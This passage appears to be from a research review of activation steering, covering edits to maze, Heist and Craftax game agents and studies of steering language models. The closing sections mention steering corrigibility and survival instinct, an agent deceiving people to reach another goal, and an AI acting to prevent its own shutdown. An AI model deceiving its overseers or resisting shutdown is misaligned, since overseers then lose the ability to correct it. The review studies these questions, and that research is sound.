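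In the maze network, by contrast, eleven of the 128 channels at one layer visibly track the cheese. The Cape Town researchers suggest that networks with one goal may represent goals differently from networks with several. That is possible, but there is only one network of each kind, and the two also differ in depth, training levels and game. A task with several kinds of object does not always lead to shared channels either. The Sokoban network in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* has separate groups of channels for object locations and planned moves.

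The contrast is also weaker in the Heist network's first layer, where five channels identify the blue key with over 90% accuracy, five identify the red key, and three identify the gem. The network therefore starts with specialized detectors and mixes their signals later. In summarizing the maze work, the researchers overstate the difference by writing that ablating single cheese channels could retarget the agent. The retargeting came from adding a strong false signal rather than setting a channel to zero.

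### Adding one number to a whole layer

If the level of activation marks the current target, shifting the level might change the target. The researchers tested this in a cross-shaped maze with no locks and one object in each of its four arms, placed at random. They added the same constant, c, to every activation in a layer:

A′ = A + c

They tried many values of c and counted which object the agent collected. These are the main results:

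| Layer | Constant added | Object collected |
|---|---|---|
| conv4a | 0 (no edit) | Blue key, 93% |
| conv4a | +4.8 | Green key, 94% |
| conv4a | −5.8 | Red key, 52% |
| conv2a | +0.30 | Red key, 75% |
| conv2a | +0.40 | Gem, 12.2% |

Editing the first layer worked best for the gem, which the agent then collected in up to 50% of trials, compared with 3% when editing conv4a. At the extremes, the agent more often collected nothing, but it could still generally navigate.

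The researchers also tried steering vectors like the maze team's, which push the agent towards or away from a particular object. They report that these gave far less precise control than the constant did, but they publish no figures for the comparison. They had searched a range of constants for ones that worked, so the comparison depends partly on whether they tuned the vectors as thoroughly. They also admit that it is hard to predict which constant will lead the agent to which object.

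So blunt an edit can have such a specific effect because the next layer doesn't weight its inputs equally. A constant is also a steering vector, one whose entries are all equal. Each unit in the next layer multiplies its inputs by its own weights and adds up the results. Suppose one unit has weights of 2 and 1, and another has weights of 1 and −1. Adding 4.8 to both inputs raises the first unit's total by 14.4 and leaves the second unit's total unchanged.

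### Marking where the agent still has to go

The level of activation seems to follow the agent's current target. The researchers recorded whole episodes and found that the average activation of some channels jumped upwards whenever the agent collected an object. In channel 18 of conv4a, the average rose from −12.6 at the start to −0.8 by the end.

The layout of the channel explained the jumps. Strongly negative values covered the parts of the maze the agent still had to visit. When the agent collected an object, the values around that object rose to nearly zero. The researchers call this spatial gating.

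Spatial gating can explain part of the steering. Early in a level, many objects are left to collect, so the activations are very negative. Raising them all by 4.8 makes the rest of the network respond as it would later in the level, after the blue key is gone, so the agent heads for the green key. By the same logic, larger increases should send it to the red key and then to the gem. The results in conv2a roughly follow that order, with the agent going to the red key at +0.30 and sometimes to the gem at +0.40. In conv4a, however, the agent went to the red key when a negative constant was added, which should make the network respond as it would earlier in the level. The researchers say they don't know why, and suggest that the signal might somehow wrap around.

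The researchers tested the mechanism more directly by clamping activations, which means holding them at a fixed value. In the cross maze, they clamped the activations in three of the four arms to zero. The maze didn't change, and the agent could still enter every arm, but it went to the unclamped arm in 100% of the tests. When the researchers shuffled the objects among the arms, the agent still avoided the clamped arms, regardless of which objects were in them.

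The researchers removed channels from the clamping edit one at a time for as long as it still worked every time, which left 13 of the layer's 32 channels. Leaving out one of those 13 could cut the success rate by up to 25%. Removing channels in a different order might have left a different set, so other channels may also matter.

The clamping result is the strongest in the study, and it also helps clarify what the negative values mean. The researchers describe these values both as suppressing objects that the agent should leave for later, with the suppression lifting as it makes progress, and as marking places worth visiting. If negative values suppressed an object, setting them to zero should draw the agent to it. The agent stayed away, so the second description fits better.

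It is less clear how the later layers would use a strongly negative value. If the Heist network sets negative values to zero before the next computation, as the maze network does, then −12.6 and 0 have the same effect on later layers, and clamping a region to zero can only have worked by removing positive values. Clamping only the negative values in a region, and then only the positive ones, could test this.

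Readers of the maze work disagreed about whether an edit changes a goal or a perception, and clamping raises the same question. Setting all of a region's activations to zero removes whatever the layer encodes about that arm, including the object in it. An agent that detects only one object will go to that one, even if its priorities have not changed. To separate these possibilities, the researchers could delete the three objects from the picture and compare the agent's action probabilities with those under clamping.

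### From choosing an object to choosing a direction

The researchers also trained linear probes on each layer to predict the current target and the direction the agent should move. Accuracy for the target was 20.0% in the first layer, 96.6% in conv2a and 99.3% in conv3a, but fell to 76.8% in fc2, the second fully connected layer. Accuracy for direction was highest in fc2, at 67.3%. They concluded that the network identifies its target first and then works out the route, and that edits to the convolutional layers work because they come before the network works out the route.

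The first half of this claim is better supported than the second. Direction accuracy had already reached 63.6% in conv3a, so the fully connected layers improved it by less than four percentage points. It also dropped to about chance in the last layer, fc3, where the researchers say the network forms its action probabilities. That is odd, because the output that chooses the agent's moves should predict well where it is heading.

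The 20.0% for the first layer is also puzzling, because some single channels there identify an object with over 90% accuracy. A probe on the whole layer should be able to use those channels and ignore the others. The two measurements may not be comparable, since spotting a blue key is easier than working out which of four objects comes next.

### Could separate detectors be hidden in the shared channels?

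A channel that responds to several objects may be helping to represent more than one concept. Layers often represent more concepts than they have channels, so each channel takes part in several. Interpretability researchers call such channels polysemantic. If the Heist network's channels are polysemantic, the network might still have a distinct signal for each object, spread over several channels and not obvious from any one of them.

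The Cape Town researchers checked this with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that learns to convert a layer's activations into a larger set of numbers, called latents, and then reconstruct the original activations from them. A penalty during training keeps most latents at zero at any one time. Ideally, each latent then stands for a single concept, even if the channels don't. The researchers trained five autoencoders for each of conv3a and conv4a, with four times as many latents as channels.

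The reconstructions preserved 99.6% of the agent's performance for conv4a and 102% for conv3a, where the excess over 100% is probably noise. But the latents didn't separate by object. They showed the same shifts in level as the channels, and a single latent could send the agent to several different objects.

This makes hidden detectors less likely but doesn't rule them out. The autoencoders processed one grid position at a time, so they couldn't have found a signal that depends on a pattern across positions. They also explained nearly 100% of the variation in the activations, which may mean that the penalty was too mild to stop them from coming close to copying their input. Still, the result agrees with the other evidence, because if the network stores the current target as a level, an autoencoder would have nothing to separate.

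### Why an edit can work without the network's own mechanism

In another set of tests, the researchers set one channel or latent to a chosen value at a single location in a maze with all four objects. Different ranges of values sent the agent to different objects. However, most of the values that worked were well above the 99.9th percentile of activations in normal play.

A small example shows why this matters. Suppose an agent turns left whenever

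2a + 0.1b > 1

and that in ordinary play both a and b stay between −1 and 1. The second term then never contributes more than 0.1, so a almost always decides. If an experimenter sets b to 20, the second term becomes 2, and the agent turns left even when a is 0. The edit works every time, and the experimenter might conclude that b is where the agent stores its choice of direction. In ordinary play, b hardly matters.

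The researchers draw this distinction too. They regard the single-location tests as a way to explore what the weights make possible, and don't claim that the network normally chooses its target this way. They are also cautious about the added constants, which put the whole layer into an unusual state and may work through a different mechanism from the one the network normally uses. The same doubt applies to the strong edits to channel 55 in the maze network. The researchers rely most on clamping, because the activations are often zero in normal play and a region at zero resembles one where the agent has already collected the object.

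These results come from one game and one small network, mostly from a single saved copy of it. The researchers also found spatial gating in other copies from the same training run, but the roles of individual channels had drifted. The list of 13 channels might therefore be out of date after a little more training, even if the general mechanism survives. The researchers say the most important next step is to repeat the work in other games and with other network designs.

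### Looking for goals in Craftax

The Craftax study began with a more ambitious aim, which was to find a general planning ability in the agent and direct it at a new goal. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* reports the same experiments as *Searching for Goals*, which came out of the MATS research programme. The agent reads a symbolic description of its surroundings and stores past observations. The researchers chose Craftax because it seemed likely to reward planning. It has no single end goal, many tasks require others first (a pickaxe needs a crafting table, which needs wood), and the same fighting and movement skills serve many purposes.

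They first looked for a goal in the activations, using linear probes to predict four things:

- the next achievement for which the agent would receive a reward
- the next type of item it would gather
- the next item it would craft
- the next square it would interact with

These probes did no better than probes given only the raw observation, and they failed as steering vectors. The Heist study does not include this comparison with raw images. It would be worth adding because in Heist, too, an observer can usually tell the next target from the remaining keys.

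The researchers had more success when they copied the weights that had changed most in retrained agents into the original agent. They retrained each agent for 50 million steps, rewarding it for only one thing and penalizing large changes to its weights. Of the twelve rewards they used, four were for killing a type of creature (cows, snails, zombies or skeletons), four for gathering a material, two for making torches or arrows, and two for placing stone on water or lava. They measured each edited agent's reward over 1,000 episodes.

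When the researchers copied the sets of weights for two rewards at once and averaged any weights that appeared in both, the agent mostly pursued both goals.

The sets for similar tasks had more weights in common. Those for hunting zombies and hunting skeletons overlapped a good deal, which makes sense because both require exploring, surviving and fighting. When the researchers repeated the training for one reward with five different environment seeds, many of the same weights changed each time. If each run had picked its top 0.5% of weights at random, the expected number common to all five would be

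5,000,000 × 0.005^5 ≈ 0.00002

or practically none. The researchers take the overlap as evidence that these weights really do belong to the task.

Chance is a weak baseline here, however, because all five runs started from the same trained agent, and some weights may change a lot whatever the new reward is. A fairer test would check whether two runs with the same reward share more of their changed weights than two runs with different rewards. The overlap between different goals suggests that at least some of the changes aren't specific to one task.

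The researchers call the outcome inconclusive. They lean towards the view that the copied weights only strengthen reflexes, which they compare to shards, but the weights might instead evaluate how attractive an action is given a goal, in which case copying them would change something like a value. The experiments also don't show that the method could give the agent a goal unrelated to its earlier training, because ten of the twelve rewards were for things it already had some reason to do in normal play, and the other two were for actions that help it get around.

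The two studies don't support the general claim that one can edit goals in the activations of a maze agent but not in those of a more complicated one, because they also differ in their targets and methods. The Heist network keeps the layout of the maze, so the researchers could choose a place and edit the activations there. Most of the targets in Craftax were events, such as crafting an item, with no fixed place in the network. The Craftax researchers also report only one way of editing activations, with vectors taken from probes. In Heist, the more obvious steering vectors did poorly too, and adding a constant to the whole layer worked much better.

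## How much does one small network tell us about larger systems?

The maze results were a good early sign that simple activation edits could change the behaviour of larger networks, and later experiments on language models confirmed this. The maze results are weaker evidence that such edits work reliably, and even weaker evidence that they can change what a capable system is trying to achieve.

### The algebraic value-editing conjecture

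In their March 2023 post, Mini and colleagues proposed the "algebraic value-editing conjecture", which says that researchers can deeply change many of a model's alignment-relevant properties by doing arithmetic on its activations, without retraining it. For example, researchers could make a "niceness vector" for a language model by running it on one text that invites a nice reply and another that doesn't, then subtracting the second set of activations from the first. They would add this vector to the model's activations whenever it runs.

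In his post on the top-right vector, Turner imagined applying the same method to a person. Researchers would record someone's brain activity while they watched television and smelled a donut, subtract the activity recorded without the donut, and add the difference to the person's brain activity at work. If the conjecture held for people, the person would then want donuts. He also imagined subtracting a vector for reasoning about deception from an AI system's activations.

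Turner pointed out that if vectors combined without interfering with each other, n vectors would give 5^n possible settings, because researchers could add or subtract each one, strongly or weakly, or leave it out. Ten vectors would give nearly ten million combinations.

Turner was ambivalent about strong versions of the conjecture. Early in the project, he gave a 60% chance that the method could quickly remove or modify a language model's values without further training. On 4 March 2023 he lowered this to 35%, because a few other vectors had failed in the maze agent. Five days later he raised it to 65%, citing more results and related work he had learned about. Over the same period, his estimate for agents that play Atari games went from 50% to 30% and then to 80%. He added that even if the method worked on language models, it might not work well, deeply or reliably.

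### Was the first success a fair sample?

The argument for the conjecture starts with how easily Mini and colleagues found the cheese vector. Nobody had trained the network to be steerable, it was the first one they examined, and the vector was the first edit they tried. If simple edits worked only in rare networks or after a long search, their first attempt would probably have failed. They therefore thought a simple approach might even remove deception from a sophisticated model.

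Like most language models, the maze network wasn't trained to be steerable. But the team chose it partly because its environment is easy to draw and interpret, which may also make the network easier to steer. The cheese vector worked in twelve of the related networks too, but they shared the same design and nearly the same task, so we can't tell from them how other kinds of network would respond.

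The first edit worked, but Turner then failed to find any other vectors in January. Suppose simple edits work either half the time or one time in twenty. A success on the first try is ten times as likely at the higher rate. Turner doesn't give the number of failures, but three would be about seven times as likely at the lower rate, which would cancel most of the evidence from the first success. The top-right vector was a second success, although less of a blind guess because it built on Grietzer's observation about the corner.

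Some of the published examples also make steering look easier than it was. Mini and colleagues say they chose their opening animation "to look cool" and warn that some targets are harder to reach. They also tuned the channel 55 edit by hand. These choices matter less for the cheese vector, which worked on 100 consecutive seeds without tuning its strength, although it may work well at only one layer.

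The cheese vector was an easy success, but this one case is weak evidence that such steering is common, because that inference assumes the maze network is typical.

### Why this network may be unusually easy to steer

The maze network keeps a map of the maze, so a target is a position on a grid. To choose a new target, the team only had to put a high value in a different cell, because the next convolutions treat every cell alike. A language model has no such grid for properties like honesty or flattery, so researchers have to find a direction for each one from examples. This difference may also be why activation edits worked in the Heist agent, which keeps a map too, but not in the Craftax agent.

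The agent's target, the cheese, is also visible, so the team could delete it from a picture without changing anything else. A single pair of pictures therefore isolated its effect. Nobody can remove niceness from a paragraph that cleanly, because a nice reply and a nasty one also differ in their words, and often in length and topic, and all of these differences enter the vector. Averaging over many pairs removes differences that vary at random, but not those that usually accompany niceness. If the nice replies are nearly always longer, the vector will also encode length.

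The maze network has no memory, which limits the damage an edit can do. If an edit causes a wrong move, the mouse ends up on a different square, but the network's next input is still a picture of an ordinary maze. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its input includes the text it has already written, so an odd phrase caused by an edit becomes part of the input for everything that follows.

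The maze network also performs only one short task, so the team could check most of its abilities by looking at a vector field. A language model that becomes more polite after an edit might become worse at arithmetic or more willing to help with a crime, and researchers will notice only if they test for those changes.

Finally, the network has more capacity than the task needs. Turner estimated that it was at least four times too large, because a version with a quarter as many channels did equally well. That version has only about a sixteenth of the weights, since most convolutions connect every input channel to every output channel. With so much spare capacity, the larger network may be able to use separate channels for the cheese and for other things, so changing the cheese signals would disturb less of its other processing. This is plausible, but the team didn't report testing it by steering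 the smaller network.

Language models are better suited to this kind of steering in one respect. Most of them are transformers, in which each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. A vector added to this total passes directly to all later layers. The maze network has only short connections of this kind, within its residual blocks, which is one reason Turner was puzzled that his edits worked.

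### From mazes to language models

The idea for the cheese vector came partly from work on language models. Mini and colleagues write that earlier work on a "truth vector" inspired it, and they cite Subramani and colleagues, who had used differences between vectors to change the style of sentences.

On 13 May 2023, two months after the first maze post, Turner and others published results on GPT-2-XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Their method, activation addition, takes the difference between a model's activations on two contrasting prompts and adds it while the model is writing. A post on contrastive activation addition in Llama 2, a larger model, followed in January 2024. This method averages the difference over many pairs of examples:

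v = (1/N) × Σ (h⁺ − h⁻)

Each pair is one question with two opposite answers. Here h⁺ denotes the activations at the answer that shows the behaviour, h⁻ those at the answer that doesn't, and N the number of pairs. Researchers steer the model by adding αv to the residual stream at one layer. As with the cheese vector, α sets the strength and direction.

Later in 2024, Anthropic released Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. The release made activation steering widely known, although Anthropic had found the steering direction with a sparse autoencoder rather than by subtracting one run's activations from another's.

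### How reliable is steering in language models?

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tested contrastive activation addition on seven behaviours in four models with seven to eight billion parameters. The behaviours included sycophancy, refusal, corrigibility (accepting correction) and survival instinct. Raj tried to increase and decrease each one, which gave 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction.

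For each combination, Raj built a vector from one set of questions and used a second set to choose the layer. Raj then looked for the strength that changed the behaviour most without lowering accuracy on three general tests by more than 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. After settling these choices, Raj checked on new questions whether the behaviour still changed and the accuracy loss stayed within the limit.

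| Accuracy loss allowed | Combinations with a usable strength | Of these, passed on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

The vectors usually changed the intended behaviour. On average, they moved the probability of the matching answer by about 12 percentage points in the intended direction, while random vectors of the same size had almost no effect. The failures were mostly due to lost accuracy. Some of the failures at the 1-point limit may have occurred because Raj required strong evidence that the loss was small. The best layer varied from about a third of the way through a model to about 70%.

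The three general tests didn't detect all the damage. With the settings chosen for the 3-point limit, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by an average of 10 points, although the fall was statistically clear in only 14 of the 56 cases.

Steering was also less reliable when the models wrote freely than when they chose between two answers. On a scale from 0 to 4, steering moved the average sycophancy score from 2.29 down to 1.35 or up to 2.77. But the score for hallucination (making things up) rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 whether Raj steered towards it or away from it. In a few cases, steered versions of Llama 3.1 didn't finish their answers even when allowed 4,096 tokens. Another language model assigned the scores, and Raj didn't check them against human ratings.

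A user can also change a model's behaviour just by asking. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 19 kinds of activation steering with prompting and retraining on two of Google's Gemma 2 models. In their main prompting method, a language model turns the target concept into a short instruction, which they put before the user's request. The table gives results for the smaller model on English requests. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 2 for relevance, fluency and how clearly they expressed the concept.

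| Method | Gain in target concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Difference of averages | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| A-PSR, a learned method that varies the strength by token | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |

The difference of averages, the method closest to the cheese vector, did worse than prompting on all three measures. With A-PSR, answers expressed the concept more strongly than with prompting but were less relevant. When Yang and colleagues combined eleven measures of side effects, no activation method on either model had a stronger effect than prompting without also causing more side effects.

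The comparison may be somewhat unfair to simple vectors. Yang and colleagues applied all the single-layer methods at layer 20, which is about three-quarters of the way through the smaller model and later than any of the layers that worked best for Raj. But the gap is large, and other evidence supports the same conclusion. Turner and Mark Kurzeja trained steering vectors that raised the scores of two Gemini 1.5 models by over 10% on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions. After Google updated the models, prompting improved so much that the vectors no longer beat it, and Turner and Kurzeja ended the project.

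In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) are more positive about the token-by-token approach behind A-PSR. They report that it compares well with prompting on an earlier benchmark and when giving a model a persona, but that prompting is still better for complex instructions.

### Changing one behaviour changes others

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured how much steering one behaviour affects others. Ong and colleagues listed 67 behaviours, such as being concise, showing initiative and detecting harmful intent, and made a vector for each in three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. In each model, between 47 and 52 of the vectors reliably changed the intended behaviour. They applied each of these effective vectors at five strengths and had another model score the resulting answers for all 67 behaviours.

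Steering caused a side effect in 33% to 50% of the pairs tested, or roughly 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. A typical side effect moved the score by 0.20 to 0.25 on a scale from 1 to 4. Random vectors moved it by only about 0.007, so the side effects came from what the vectors encoded and not merely from disturbing the model.

In one model, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose its uncertainty more, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The similarity between two vectors is the same in both directions, so researchers can't predict side effects from similarity alone. Similarity explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects.

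About 64% of the variation followed a single pattern, in which answers became more elaborate or more terse. The side effects had only about five effective dimensions. This makes Turner's millions of combinations less promising. Ong and colleagues steered one behaviour at a time, so they didn't test combinations directly. But if fifty vectors mostly push a model along the same few dimensions, many of their combinations will have similar effects or partly cancel each other.

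### When a straight line is the wrong path

Adding a vector moves the activations in a straight line, which works only if the network represents the concept along a straight line. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 sets of questions with Llama 2. Steering was more reliable when the differences between paired activations pointed in similar directions, and when the two kinds of example were well separated along the vector. Braun concludes that steering becomes unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents a behaviour.

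*Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a paper from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports that when Llama 3.1 answers questions about days of the week, its activations for the seven days form a rough circle. Moving an activation around the circle from Monday to Friday makes the model favour Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday on the way, while moving it in a straight line produces words that aren't days.

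If the days were evenly spaced on a perfect circle, the midpoint of the line from Monday to Friday would be only 22% of the way from the centre to the circle. That is far from the activations for any day, so the later layers receive an input they don't normally process.

The network doesn't represent the cheese's location along a straight line either. Averaging the activations for cheese on the left and cheese on the right would give two faint patches, one on each side, instead of a single patch in the middle. The maze team avoided this problem because they could put a high value directly in the middle of the network's map. The cheese vector avoided it too, because it only had to cancel the network's response to a single piece of cheese.

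### What the forecast got right

After Golden Gate Claude appeared, Turner commented on the March post by Mini and colleagues, calling himself "extremely prescient" about steering. He recalled that in January 2023 he had seen the cheese vector work in only a few mazes, but immediately gave a 60% chance that the technique would be a big deal for language models. He also argued that researchers should cite the maze and GPT-2 papers more often.

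Turner deserves credit for putting a number on an uncertain idea early, publishing it along with his later doubts, and helping develop the method in language models. The experiments by Raj and by Ong and colleagues leave little doubt about the narrower claim that activation differences can change a much larger network's behaviour.

But Turner wrote that he made the forecast well before anyone had run steering vectors on language models, which is contradicted by the work by Subramani and colleagues that the March post cites. His recorded forecast was also about modifying a language model's values, which is a stronger claim than that the technique would become important. A method can be very useful for changing a model's tone or favourite subject without changing its values.

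The evidence that such steering is common is mixed. Ong and colleagues could steer between 70% and 78% of the behaviours they tested, which is a lot for such a simple method. But they and Raj first had to find suitable layers and strengths, and the changes often had side effects. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) also found that how well three other steering methods worked varied substantially across up to 36 models. These studies mostly used fairly small models, so they don't show whether steering gets easier or harder in the largest ones.

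There is much less evidence that steering changes the goals of a capable agent. Raj steered corrigibility and survival instinct but measured them only with two-choice questions. If a model more often chooses the answer that favours its own survival, that doesn't show it would act to prevent a shutdown. The maze agent did act on its edited activations, but the edits may have changed only where it located the cheese or an open path.

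Removing deception would be harder than hiding cheese from the maze agent, because an agent might deceive people to reach some other goal, using the same knowledge of people that it needs to be helpful. Subtracting a "deception vector" might stop one kind of lie but leave the goal in place, and the agent could then look for another way to reach it. Mini and colleagues answered "Probably not" and then "But maybe" to their own question of whether researchers might one day simply subtract the deception.
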